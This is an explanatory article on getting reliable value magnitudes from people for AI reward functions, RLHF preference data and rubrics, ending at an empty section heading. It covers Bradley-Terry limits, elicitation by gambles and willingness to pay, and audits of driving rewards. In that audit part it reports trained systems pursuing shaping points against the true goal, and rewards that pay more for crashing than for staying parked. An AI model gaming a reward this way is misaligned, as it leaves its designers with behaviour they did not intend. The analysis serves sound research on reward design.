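# Getting reliable value magnitudes from people for AI reward functions and preference data

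## What value magnitudes are and where AI training uses them

A value magnitude is a number that measures how much better or worse one outcome is than another. AI developers need these numbers because many training methods work by raising a numeric score. That score often comes from people, such as engineers who write scoring rules, experts who assign points to the features of a good answer, and paid workers who compare a chatbot's answers.

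Suppose a chatbot answers two questions, and each answer is compared with a rival. One answer gives accurate health information where its rival gives dangerous medical advice. The other is identical to its rival except that it lacks an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone will prefer the chatbot's answer both times, and a record of wins will count the two wins equally. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar case to compare two models. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt (a user's question or instruction), while Model B has better spelling and style on two others. Model B leads by two wins to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, as in the paper's illustration, Model A leads by 100 to 0.4.

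An ordinal judgment gives only an order, while a cardinal judgment also gives differences whose sizes can be compared. The record of wins is ordinal, so it omits the sizes of the differences, and the choice between the two models depends on those sizes.

### Three places where people supply the numbers

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numeric reward for what happens, and training makes better-rewarded behavior more likely. The reward function computes this reward, and a designer often writes it by hand as a weighted sum. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the example of a car trip, with terms for its duration, its cost, its peak acceleration and the passenger's satisfaction. The weights express the value magnitudes. A designer who deducts one point per minute and two per dollar has valued a dollar at two minutes, perhaps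 without realizing it. Designers commonly choose weights by trial and error, watching the trained system and changing the weights until its behavior looks right. The 11 practitioners in the user study of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) worked similarly on a simulated lunar landing, setting weights, rewatching video clips and adjusting the weights until satisfied.

It is hard to write a rule of that sort for a good conversation, so developers of language models collect preference data. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. The reward model assigns one score to each response (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026), and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback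 (RLHF). Labelers do not have to give a number, because the usual statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, infers the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. Many labelers do mark how strong their preference is, which raises the question of whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026). According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly train on relative rankings and often keep separate ratings of single responses only as supplementary data.

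Rubrics use explicit numbers again. A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, each worth some number of points, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on the criteria (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer. An expert might give ten points for sending a patient to hospital and two for plain language. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that responses that satisfy quite different criteria can receive the same reward. In the medical example, a response that omits the hospital but meets five two-point presentation criteria would score the same as one that only sends the patient there. That is acceptable only if the expert intended this trade-off.

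Some training doesn't need these human numbers because a program can verify the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that human preference data may matter less as such training spreads, but say it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Leading developers still pay for it. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its tests, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers who help improve the company's models.

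### What different scales permit

Hand-written rewards, reward models and rubrics all involve adding up values. The designer of a hand-written reward adds minutes to dollars, a rubric adds points for unrelated qualities, and RLHF trades off a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. These sums make sense only if one unit represents the same amount of value everywhere, and writing down a number doesn't guarantee this.

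The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members finished about as far apart as they had started. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose. Statisticians have disputed his typology ever since (for example, Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*), but three of his scale types are useful here.

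An **ordinal scale** conveys only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other increasing series of numbers would work as well. Opinion ratings may also be only ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* observes that on a seven-point scale of agreement, there is no evident reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Averaging such ratings is risky because the result can depend on which numbers label the grades. If one chatbot earns ratings of 1 and 5 on two prompts and another earns 4 and 4, the averages are 3 and 4, so the second chatbot is ahead. If the top grade is labeled 10 instead of 5, the order of the grades stays the same, but the averages become 5.5 and 4. The first chatbot is now ahead, although no labeler has changed any judgment. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often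 leads to fruitful results, but added that the averages err to the extent that the steps are unequal. This is less reassuring for a developer about to train a model on the averages than for a psychologist summarizing test scores.

On an **interval scale**, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The standard example is Celsius, where the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. The two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Averages are meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios of values are not, because they depend on where the zero is. The ratio of 60 to 30 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

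A **ratio scale**, such as length or an amount of money, has a true zero, and you can change only its unit. Changing the unit preserves ratios, so four dollars is twice two dollars, and 400 cents is twice 200 cents. On a five-point rating scale, a 4 is not twice a 2, because the grades could just as well be numbered from 0 to 4. Those ratings would then be 3 and 1, and one would be three times the other.

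How much of this does AI training require? Whitfill and Slocum give an exact answer for the case in which one values a language model by its expected reward, summed over prompts. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Two reward scales r₁ and r₂ then rank all possible models in the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The term b(x) can differ between prompts because the model has to answer every prompt, so a bonus added to every possible answer has no effect. The multiplier a must be the same for all prompts, so that a unit of improvement is worth as much on a medical prompt as on a spelling prompt. People therefore don't need to say how good a response is in absolute terms, but they do need to supply differences that are comparable across prompts. Ratios of these differences are meaningful even where ratios of the outcomes are not. For example,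 a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A person can likewise say that one improvement is five times as large as another, even if it makes no sense to say that one response is five times as good as another.

Money is an attractive choice for the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they say they would give for an improvement. Amounts of money form a ratio scale, but the amounts of value they represent may not. Five dollars represents five times the value of one dollar only if each dollar means the same to the person paying. Whitfill and Slocum state this assumption explicitly, and economists call it quasi-linear utility. A dollar may also mean more to one labeler than to another, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's figures by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. This gives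 every labeler's figures the same spread, which assumes that no labeler really sees larger differences in value than the others.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Numbers of the right type can still be bad numbers. Reliability means that the same person gives the same answer when somebody asks again; the usual check, a repeat of the question after an interval, measures test-retest reliability. Agreement means that different people give the same answer. Validity means that the answer measures what the person asking meant to measure. (Textbooks often class agreement as a form of reliability, under the name "inter-rater reliability", but it is safer to keep the two apart.)

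In an invented example, two labelers estimate how many of 100 patients who followed some bad medical advice would need hospital treatment. The true figure is 60. Both labelers answer on Monday and again on Friday.

| What holds | First labeler (Mon, Fri) | Second labeler (Mon, Fri) | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability only | 10, 10 | 40, 40 | Each has a fixed but mistaken idea of the risk |
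| Agreement only | 10, 40 | 10, 40 | Both saw a run of graver cases before Friday's session |
| Validity only, on average | 45, 75 | 70, 50 | Both understand the question but guess roughly |
| Reliability and agreement, without validity | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | Both count only the patients who would die |

Validity is weak without the other two. The rough guesses average exactly 60, but each is off by at least ten patients, so they are of little use to a developer who collects only one judgment per item. The labelers who both count deaths are a worse problem, because everything a developer would ordinarily compute looks perfect. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) warns that teams labeling data rely on agreement because it is easy to calculate, and then take it as evidence of validity, although labelers can share a misreading.

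Actual labelers show the same failures. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. They also describe a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when someone else would take it to mean "emotionally supportive". That labeler may be perfectly consistent, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the difference in interpretation.

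A person's reliability can also vary with the kind of judgment. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, in sessions months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently. A single reader is weak evidence, but the result illustrates how a labeler might reliably judge which response is better and still be quite unreliable about how much better it is.

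Few studies check whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported any test-retest check. One researcher they interviewed said of checking over one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." These checks are useful because they help researchers interpret disagreement. Two labelers who each repeat their own answers but still differ probably hold different views or read the question differently, whereas if neither can repeat an answer, much of the disagreement may be noise.

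### Judgments of fact and judgments of value

The number of patients harmed in the hospital example is a matter of fact, so somebody could in principle find the true figure. But how much worse a hospital stay is than a misspelled word is a judgment of value, and there is no record to check it against. For values, the truth is normally unknown or contested, and there may be no single truth to find. Harvey and colleagues note that this can be so even for ordinary labeling tasks.

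Many of the numbers in AI training mix the two kinds of judgment. A labeler who rates the medical correction far above the spelling correction is judging both how likely the bad advice is to hurt someone and how bad the injury would be. Another labeler who gives a much lower number may disagree about the likelihood, the badness, or both. Asking for the two separately would at least make it possible to check the likelihood.

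Some questions that look like questions of value are factual. Whitfill and Slocum prefer to treat the preferences in their theory as those of the model's developer. On that reading, a labeler who tries to judge as the developer would is predicting the developer's judgment, and one can ask the developer whether the prediction is right. However, there is still nothing to check the developer's own magnitudes against.

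Judgments of value can only be checked against indirect evidence. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses and fits with the person's related attitudes. Answers that fail these tests are a poor basis for a reward function, though passing them all doesn't guarantee that the answers are about the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that people often have no magnitude in mind until asked, and put one together from whatever the question brings to their attention.

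Can people give consistent value magnitudes at all? And does a more careful procedure for asking improve on what developers mostly do now, which is to tune rewards by trial and error and give labelers an ordinary rating scale? Greater consistency alone would not show that a procedure is better, because reminding people of their previous answers would make them very consistent without bringing the numbers any closer to what they care about.

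## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about magnitude

A developer who collects only comparisons gets magnitudes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each choice as partly random. If d is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, then

P(a labeler picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give 50%. Solving for d gives the formula that turns choice frequencies into reward differences:

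d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose labelers pick A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A leads by one unit. If A wins 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 and the formula gives a lead of about 4.6 units, 4.6 times as large. Leads also add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A leads C by two units and should win 88% of the time. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people violate the model's assumptions in practice, including the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C.

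Developers usually adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, rather than counting wins and applying it by hand. This pushes each chosen response's score above the rejected one's. With either method, a one-unit gap in reward means that labelers pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, so the size of a gap reflects how consistently labelers choose between the two responses.

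### Two people with the same comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons that show only the order of a person's preferences can't guarantee that an algorithm chooses the most preferred model. In their theorem, an algorithm receives a dataset of any size, in which each entry contains a prompt, two responses and the person's preference between them. It must then choose one model from a given set of models that training could produce. No algorithm can choose the most preferred model for every possible set of models and every possible preference.

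The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better poem, and the two are otherwise identical. Ana values the medical improvement at 10 and the better poem at 1, so she prefers Model 1. Ben, who runs a poetry website, values them at 1 and 10, so he prefers Model 2. When a developer asks them to compare responses one prompt at a time, they give identical answers. Any algorithm that uses those answers will therefore return the same model for both of them, and that model will be wrong for either Ana or Ben. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they would agree on those as well.

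It is demanding to expect an algorithm to always be right, and one that assumed medicine matters more than poetry would satisfy most developers. But training does make trade-offs like the one between medicine and poetry. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a standard training run, and the loss (a measure of error) ended higher than it began for 27% of them, although the average fell.

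*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that a developer who ignores value magnitudes can end up with a model far worse than the best one available, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The paper treats training as a choice among strategies that the model has already learned. The table below adds numbers to a small example from the paper, in which the model has to use one strategy for all three prompts.

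| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Eccentric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The direct strategy beats each of the others on two prompts out of three. Standard RLHF behaves here like an election that awards points by rank, and the direct strategy wins with four points to the careful strategy's three. Yet the careful strategy has the highest total value, because it loses to the direct one by 0.1 on two prompts and beats it by 0.9 on the third. In general, with m strategies, the best model can be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

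That is a worst case, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning comes close to it. Backtracking, in which a model rechecks and corrects its work, is tedious on easy problems but valuable on hard ones. The researchers selected 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not for each, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the labeler. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. A language model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Also, because both answers in every pair were correct, the test could find only the small losses from backtracking and left out the problems that a model gets right only by backtracking.

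### Whether inconsistent choices supply the sizes

These proofs assume that people never waver. Real labelers do, and this might supply the missing magnitudes, because their choices are less consistent when two options are close in value. If Ana picked the better medical answer 99% of the time and the better poem 60% of the time, while Ben did the opposite, their datasets would no longer be identical. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. The result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the Bradley-Terry form.

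Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, defend the idea that comparisons can reveal magnitude for more realistic data, although their own method is meant to improve on it. The usual training loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted choice frequencies equal the true ones, which depend on the sizes of the gaps in value. Neural networks also tend to give similar responses similar scores, so training can in effect pool many single comparisons of similar pairs. When they tested this on simulated choices with known true values, the gaps that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learned were clearly correlated with the true gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues add that RLHF would hardly work as well as it does if it learned only the order of responses and filled in the sizes of the gaps arbitrarily.

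So comparisons contain some information about magnitude. But, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, real preference datasets usually have only one comparison per pair. One comparison gives a win rate of either 0% or 100%, and for 100% the formula returns an infinite gap. In training, a gap of 1 makes the recorded choice 73% probable, a gap of 4.6 makes it 99% probable, and every further increase makes it slightly more probable. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the network's smoothness with keeping the gaps finite. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on the network's design. They also warn that if labelers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data do not show how the value of a poem compares with the value of code.

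Repeating every comparison many times would fix the first problem but not a more basic one, which is that labeling errors limit how large a gap comparisons can measure. If labelers press the wrong button 1% of the time, no improvement can win more than 99% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6. The spelling correction and the medical correction would therefore both end up at about 4.6, even if the medical correction would win 99.99% of the time without labeling errors.

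Choice frequencies can also understate a large difference in value. If most labelers overlook a wrong dose in a long answer, the answer with the right dose might win only 55% of the time, which the formula would convert to a gap of 0.2. Choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell which response is better. This is often related to how much better it is, but developers can't rely on that relationship when the stakes are high and the flaw is subtle.

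*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the same difficulty algebraically. If the noise in people's choices differs between prompts, win rates reveal only the gap divided by the noise. A gap of 1 with one unit of noise and a gap of 10 with ten units both produce a win rate of 73%. Each prompt can then have its own unknown multiplier, so the gaps are not comparable across prompts. According to *MixDPO* (2026), existing training methods typically use a single setting for how sharply choices respond to reward, which amounts to assuming that labelers are equally decisive about everything.

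Even the form of the equation is a guess. In an older form of the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a positive strength s, and A wins with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the equation above from this form by taking the reward to be the logarithm of the strength. If the value is instead the strength itself, responses worth 0.2 and 0.1 produce a win rate of 67% for the better one, and so do responses worth 0.8 and 0.4, although the second gap is four times the first. For this version, Zhao and colleagues prove that training on noisy comparisons can still go badly wrong. Both versions predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data could show which is right.

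A win rate is also ambiguous when several people label the data. A rate of 73% might mean that every labeler slightly prefers A, or that 73% of them would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. In the second case, the "gap" of 1 reflects only the share of labelers who prefer A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score fitted to many people's comparisons reflects the rule for combining them and is not a neutral measure of human preference.

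### Questions that would identify the sizes

Economists usually infer magnitudes by asking people about risk. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a simple example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. A person would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, with winning first, safety second and losing last. Asking whether they would take the gamble shows whether winning is worth more or less than 10 to them.

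One can do the same for any three outcomes. Ask at what probability p a gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Then

u(middle) = p · u(best) + (1 − p) · u(worst),

where u is the value, or utility, of an outcome. This p is the indifference probability. If the best outcome has value 1 and the worst has value 0, the middle one has value p.

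Suppose a chatbot's best outcome is a correct diagnosis, its worst is dangerous advice, and the middle one is a recommendation to see a doctor. A developer who is indifferent at p = 0.9 values the recommendation at 0.9. The step from dangerous advice to the recommendation is then worth 0.9, and the step from there to a correct diagnosis is worth 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio is p / (1 − p), so it is very sensitive to small changes when p is near 1. At p = 0.99 it is 99 to one, eleven times the ratio at 0.9, so a person who can't decide between "90%" and "99%" leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of eleven. The same equation can also test an existing reward function, such as one for driving.

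John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such answers determine a person's utilities, apart from the zero and the unit, if the person's preferences obey certain axioms. Whitfill and Slocum use a standard set of four:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
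- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

A language model is a gamble, since it may answer the same prompt in different ways with different probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum show that a person's preferences among models obey these four axioms if and only if there is a reward function whose expected total ranks the models in the same order. So anyone who rejects one of the axioms has a reason to reject the usual objective of RLHF.

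Willingness to pay avoids probabilities. If a dollar always has the same value to the person, then, with rewards measured in dollars,

willingness to pay = r(better response) − r(worse response).

Whitfill and Slocum, who went on to collect more than 25,000 such judgments, prove that with enough of them a developer can always find the most preferred model. The proof depends on the assumption about money. Somebody with $150 to spend will usually feel the loss of the second $50 more than the loss of the first. That person might pay $50 for one improvement and only $80 for another that is twice as valuable, so the answers would understate exactly the large improvements that the method is supposed to detect. (One can replace money with a reference improvement worth 1 and ask for everything else in proportion, and some of their labelers did this.)

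A person can supply magnitudes without giving any numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that uses only judgments about which of two differences is larger. If the step from A to B seems as large as the step from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C, and enough of these halfway points form a measurement scale. The theorem requires a rich supply of outcomes, differences that add up consistently, and no difference that is infinitely larger than another.

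Developers might not need many of these judgments. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of numeric questions is proportional to (log m)², where m is again the number of strategies. A labeler could answer such a question by flagging an especially bad response or stating how strong one preference is. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design and calibrate these questions, and the guarantee holds only if the answers track the true values.

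### Changes to a reward that leave the answers the same

Another way to compare these questions is by how much a reward function could change without changing anyone's answers. The table applies results from Skalse and colleagues, Whitfill and Slocum, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* to a chatbot that gives one response per prompt. It assumes unlimited data.

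| What people supply | Changes that leave their answers the same | Enough to choose between models? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without noise | Any change that keeps the order of the answers to each prompt | No |
| Bradley-Terry choices, with the same known noise on every prompt | Adding a constant to all answers to a prompt | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry choices, with unknown noise that varies by prompt | Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, both different for each prompt | No |
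| Gambles among answers to a single prompt | The same | No |
| Choices between whole models, including gambles | Adding a constant for each prompt, and multiplying everything by one positive number | Yes |
| Willingness to pay, if money has constant value | Adding a constant for each prompt | Yes |

Gambles confined to one prompt don't show how the value of a medical answer compares with the value of a poem. Gambles allow that comparison if they all share the same best and worst outcomes, or if the person judges gambles that span several prompts. Choices between whole models would solve this problem completely, but Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeler might take weeks to decide between two of them.

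The added constants are harmless for a chatbot, but they can badly distort the behavior of an agent whose task may end early. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries. Adding 2 to the reward for each step gives the agent +1 for every step it stays away from the goal, so it never arrives. If labelers compare clips of equal length by their total reward, the constant cancels out, so their comparisons can't be used to determine whether the agent should hurry or delay.

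### Judging decisions instead of rewards

That last argument assumed that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. Most research on learning rewards from comparisons makes this assumption, and Knox and colleagues think it is wrong. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. Where actions have predictable results,

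regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position. The probability of choosing a clip follows the Bradley-Terry equation as before, but d is now the other clip's regret minus this clip's regret.

In two clips, the agent that gets −1 per step starts five steps from the goal. It takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a labeler who added up rewards would choose each half the time. But V is −5 at the start of both clips, −3 at the end of the first and −7 at the end of the second. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that labelers will choose the first clip 98% of the time. A developer who saw that 98% and believed that people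 add up rewards would conclude that the steps in the first clip earned four more units than those in the second, when they earned the same.

Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of cars. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so adding up rewards favors the car that is about to crash. Luck can also give a bad decision a high reward, as when someone buys a lottery ticket that happens to win.

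To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to steer a delivery van around a map, with all rewards expressed in dollars. After the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task, 50 people and 1,812 comparisons remained. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to better driving. Because the researchers told participants what everything was worth, the experiment concerns how people turn known values into choices. It can't show that people have such values for outcomes nobody has priced for them. The regret model also assumes that people recognize the best behavior when they see it, which is doubtful for a labeler who reviews an expert's work.

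The two models coincide for a single response that ends the conversation, because no reward follows it. They differ for agents and long conversations, where a response can be good mainly because of what it makes possible later. In those cases, developers may want to tell labelers whether to judge the decision or the result. Someone who judges decisions in the gamble above will prefer the clip of an agent that gambled and lost to the clip of one that played safe if winning is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Judgments of decisions can therefore reveal the best behavior even without noise, as Knox and colleagues prove in general. They still don't determine the magnitude, since a labeler would give the same answers if winning were worth 50 instead of 11.

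### What the theorems assume about people

All of these results assume a person who already has preferences of the right kind. They don't show whether labelers are like that. Some participants in the van experiment answered "can't tell", which may be a failure of completeness, and the researchers excluded those answers. Someone who would not accept any chance of a death, however small, in return for better spelling violates continuity and has no indifference probability to report. Ghafouri and colleagues describe older experiments in which people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher. If even the order of people's preferences depends on the form of the question, it is unclear which magnitudes their answers could measure.

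Formulas that turn choices into magnitudes return a number whatever the answers mean. If a labeler picks A over B in three out of four sessions, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may be a sensible summary of a weak preference that varies with what the person has in mind. But someone with no preference who picks at random will choose A exactly three times out of four in a quarter of cases. A labeler who always picks the response on the left will also choose A three times if it appears there in three of the sessions. The gap is 1.1 in all three cases, and the developer has to ask again with the responses in a different order to tell them apart.

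## Audits of hand-written reward functions and their designers

Designers who write rewards by hand seldom work out the weights from gambles or payments. Most of them use trial and error. For a self-driving car, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The designer decides what the reward will measure, such as distance covered and collisions, and guesses a weight for each.
2. A learning algorithm trains a simulated car to collect as many points as possible.
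3. The designer watches the trained car, or checks some separate measure such as the share of trips it completes.
4. If the car does something wrong, the designer changes a weight or adds a term, and training starts again.

Designers stop adjusting the weights when the behavior looks acceptable, so the final weights are the ones that worked for a particular algorithm in the situations the designer happened to watch. Nobody has to decide how many kilometers of progress are worth one collision.

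Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had designed their published reward functions for driving. All eight teams that described their process had used some version of trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reported that 92% of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward function this way. Practice seems to have changed little since then. In 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* described trial and error as the method most practitioners use.

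### Published rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the related settings, so the researchers got the rest by writing to the authors. (Reporting is still a problem elsewhere. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training models to write and repair code, asks for explicit reporting of how researchers design them.)

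Although any one weight in these papers looks harmless, comparing two of them shows the trade-offs, as in these three examples from the audit.

| Reward function | Some of its terms | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, 2019 | +0.5 for overtaking, −10 for a collision | A collision costs as much as twenty overtakings earn |
| City driving, 2018 | −100 for hitting a pedestrian, −100 for overlapping with the sidewalk | Touching the sidewalk costs as much as hitting a pedestrian |
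| City driving, 2019 | Up to 5 per tenth of a second for a good speed, −10 for a collision | About a fifth of a second of driving makes up for a collision |

In all three cases a collision also ends the trip, so the car loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. This discourages crashing once the car is on the road, but setting out and crashing may still earn more reward than staying at home.

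Knox and colleagues tested for this by comparing two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate the totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Under those seven, a car that was certain to crash halfway would get more reward by driving than by refusing to drive. They don't make a car seek out collisions, though, because a completed trip normally scores higher still.

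### How many crashes a reward allows

The other two reward functions rank the trips correctly but might still allow far too much risk. To measure how much risk they allow, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference probability, which here is the share p of successful trips at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for finishing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −5 in total for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Then

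0 = p · 10 + (1 − p) · (−5),

so p = 1/3. At that rate the car completes one trip for every two on which it crashes. The three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and include two collisions, so this reward accepts one collision per 10 km. In general,

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip,

where the 0.5 stands for the half trip before each crash.

Now suppose the designer wants at least 100,000 km per collision. The formula requires 9,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips earn 99,995 points, so the crash penalty has to be 99,995 points to cancel them out. A designer who started at −5 would have to double the penalty more than 14 times to reach that value. If the simulated car had already stopped crashing in the situations the designer watched, trial and error would give no sign that a larger penalty was needed.

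As a benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would assign a higher reward to driving than to staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this benchmark.

The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to estimate trip length for some papers and police reports miss minor bumps. Still, only very large errors could close a 2,000-fold gap. A more important limitation is that all the audited research was done in simulators, and one of the ten papers concerned a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards. The designers presumably never believed that a fifth of a second of driving was worth a crash, so the audit is evidence that people can write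 numbers that badly misrepresent values they hold quite firmly.

The designer of a reward function for driving has to weigh meters, seconds and injuries against each other, though they have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, because governments already put prices on some of the outcomes. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which means, roughly, that 100,000 people would pay $116 each for a safety measure expected to save one of them. A designer could convert a car's risk of killing someone into dollars at that rate and add it to the cost of fuel.

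Even with a common unit, designers must still choose how to measure each term. A natural measure of progress is the share of the route the car has covered. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway is as good as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes.

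### Points for looking promising

An untrained driving algorithm almost never completes a trip, so a reward given only for arriving would leave it very little to learn from. Designers therefore add points for behavior that usually leads to success, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that at least 13 of the 19 papers used it. Examples include rewards for staying near the center of the lane and for steering straight.

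Shaping points can backfire, because a trained system will pursue them even where they conflict with the goal. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The team behind the racing game reported that their car didn't take the best line around the track, partly because their reward function gave it points for staying in the middle. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight kept the shaping points separate from the true reward.

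There is a safe way to do it. The designer gives every position a "potential", such as minus the number of kilometers left to the destination, and pays the car for the change in potential at each step. Driving a kilometer closer earns 1 point and driving a kilometer back loses it again, so a car can't collect points by going in circles. Over a whole trip, the bonuses add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀,

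where Φ₀ is the potential at the start and Φₙ the potential at the end. Everything in between cancels. Most algorithms also use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, consider tasks that continue indefinitely and adjust the bonus for the discount factor. They prove that it then leaves the ranking of all possible behaviors unchanged, provided that the behaviors start from the same situation.

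### Thirty people and four numbers

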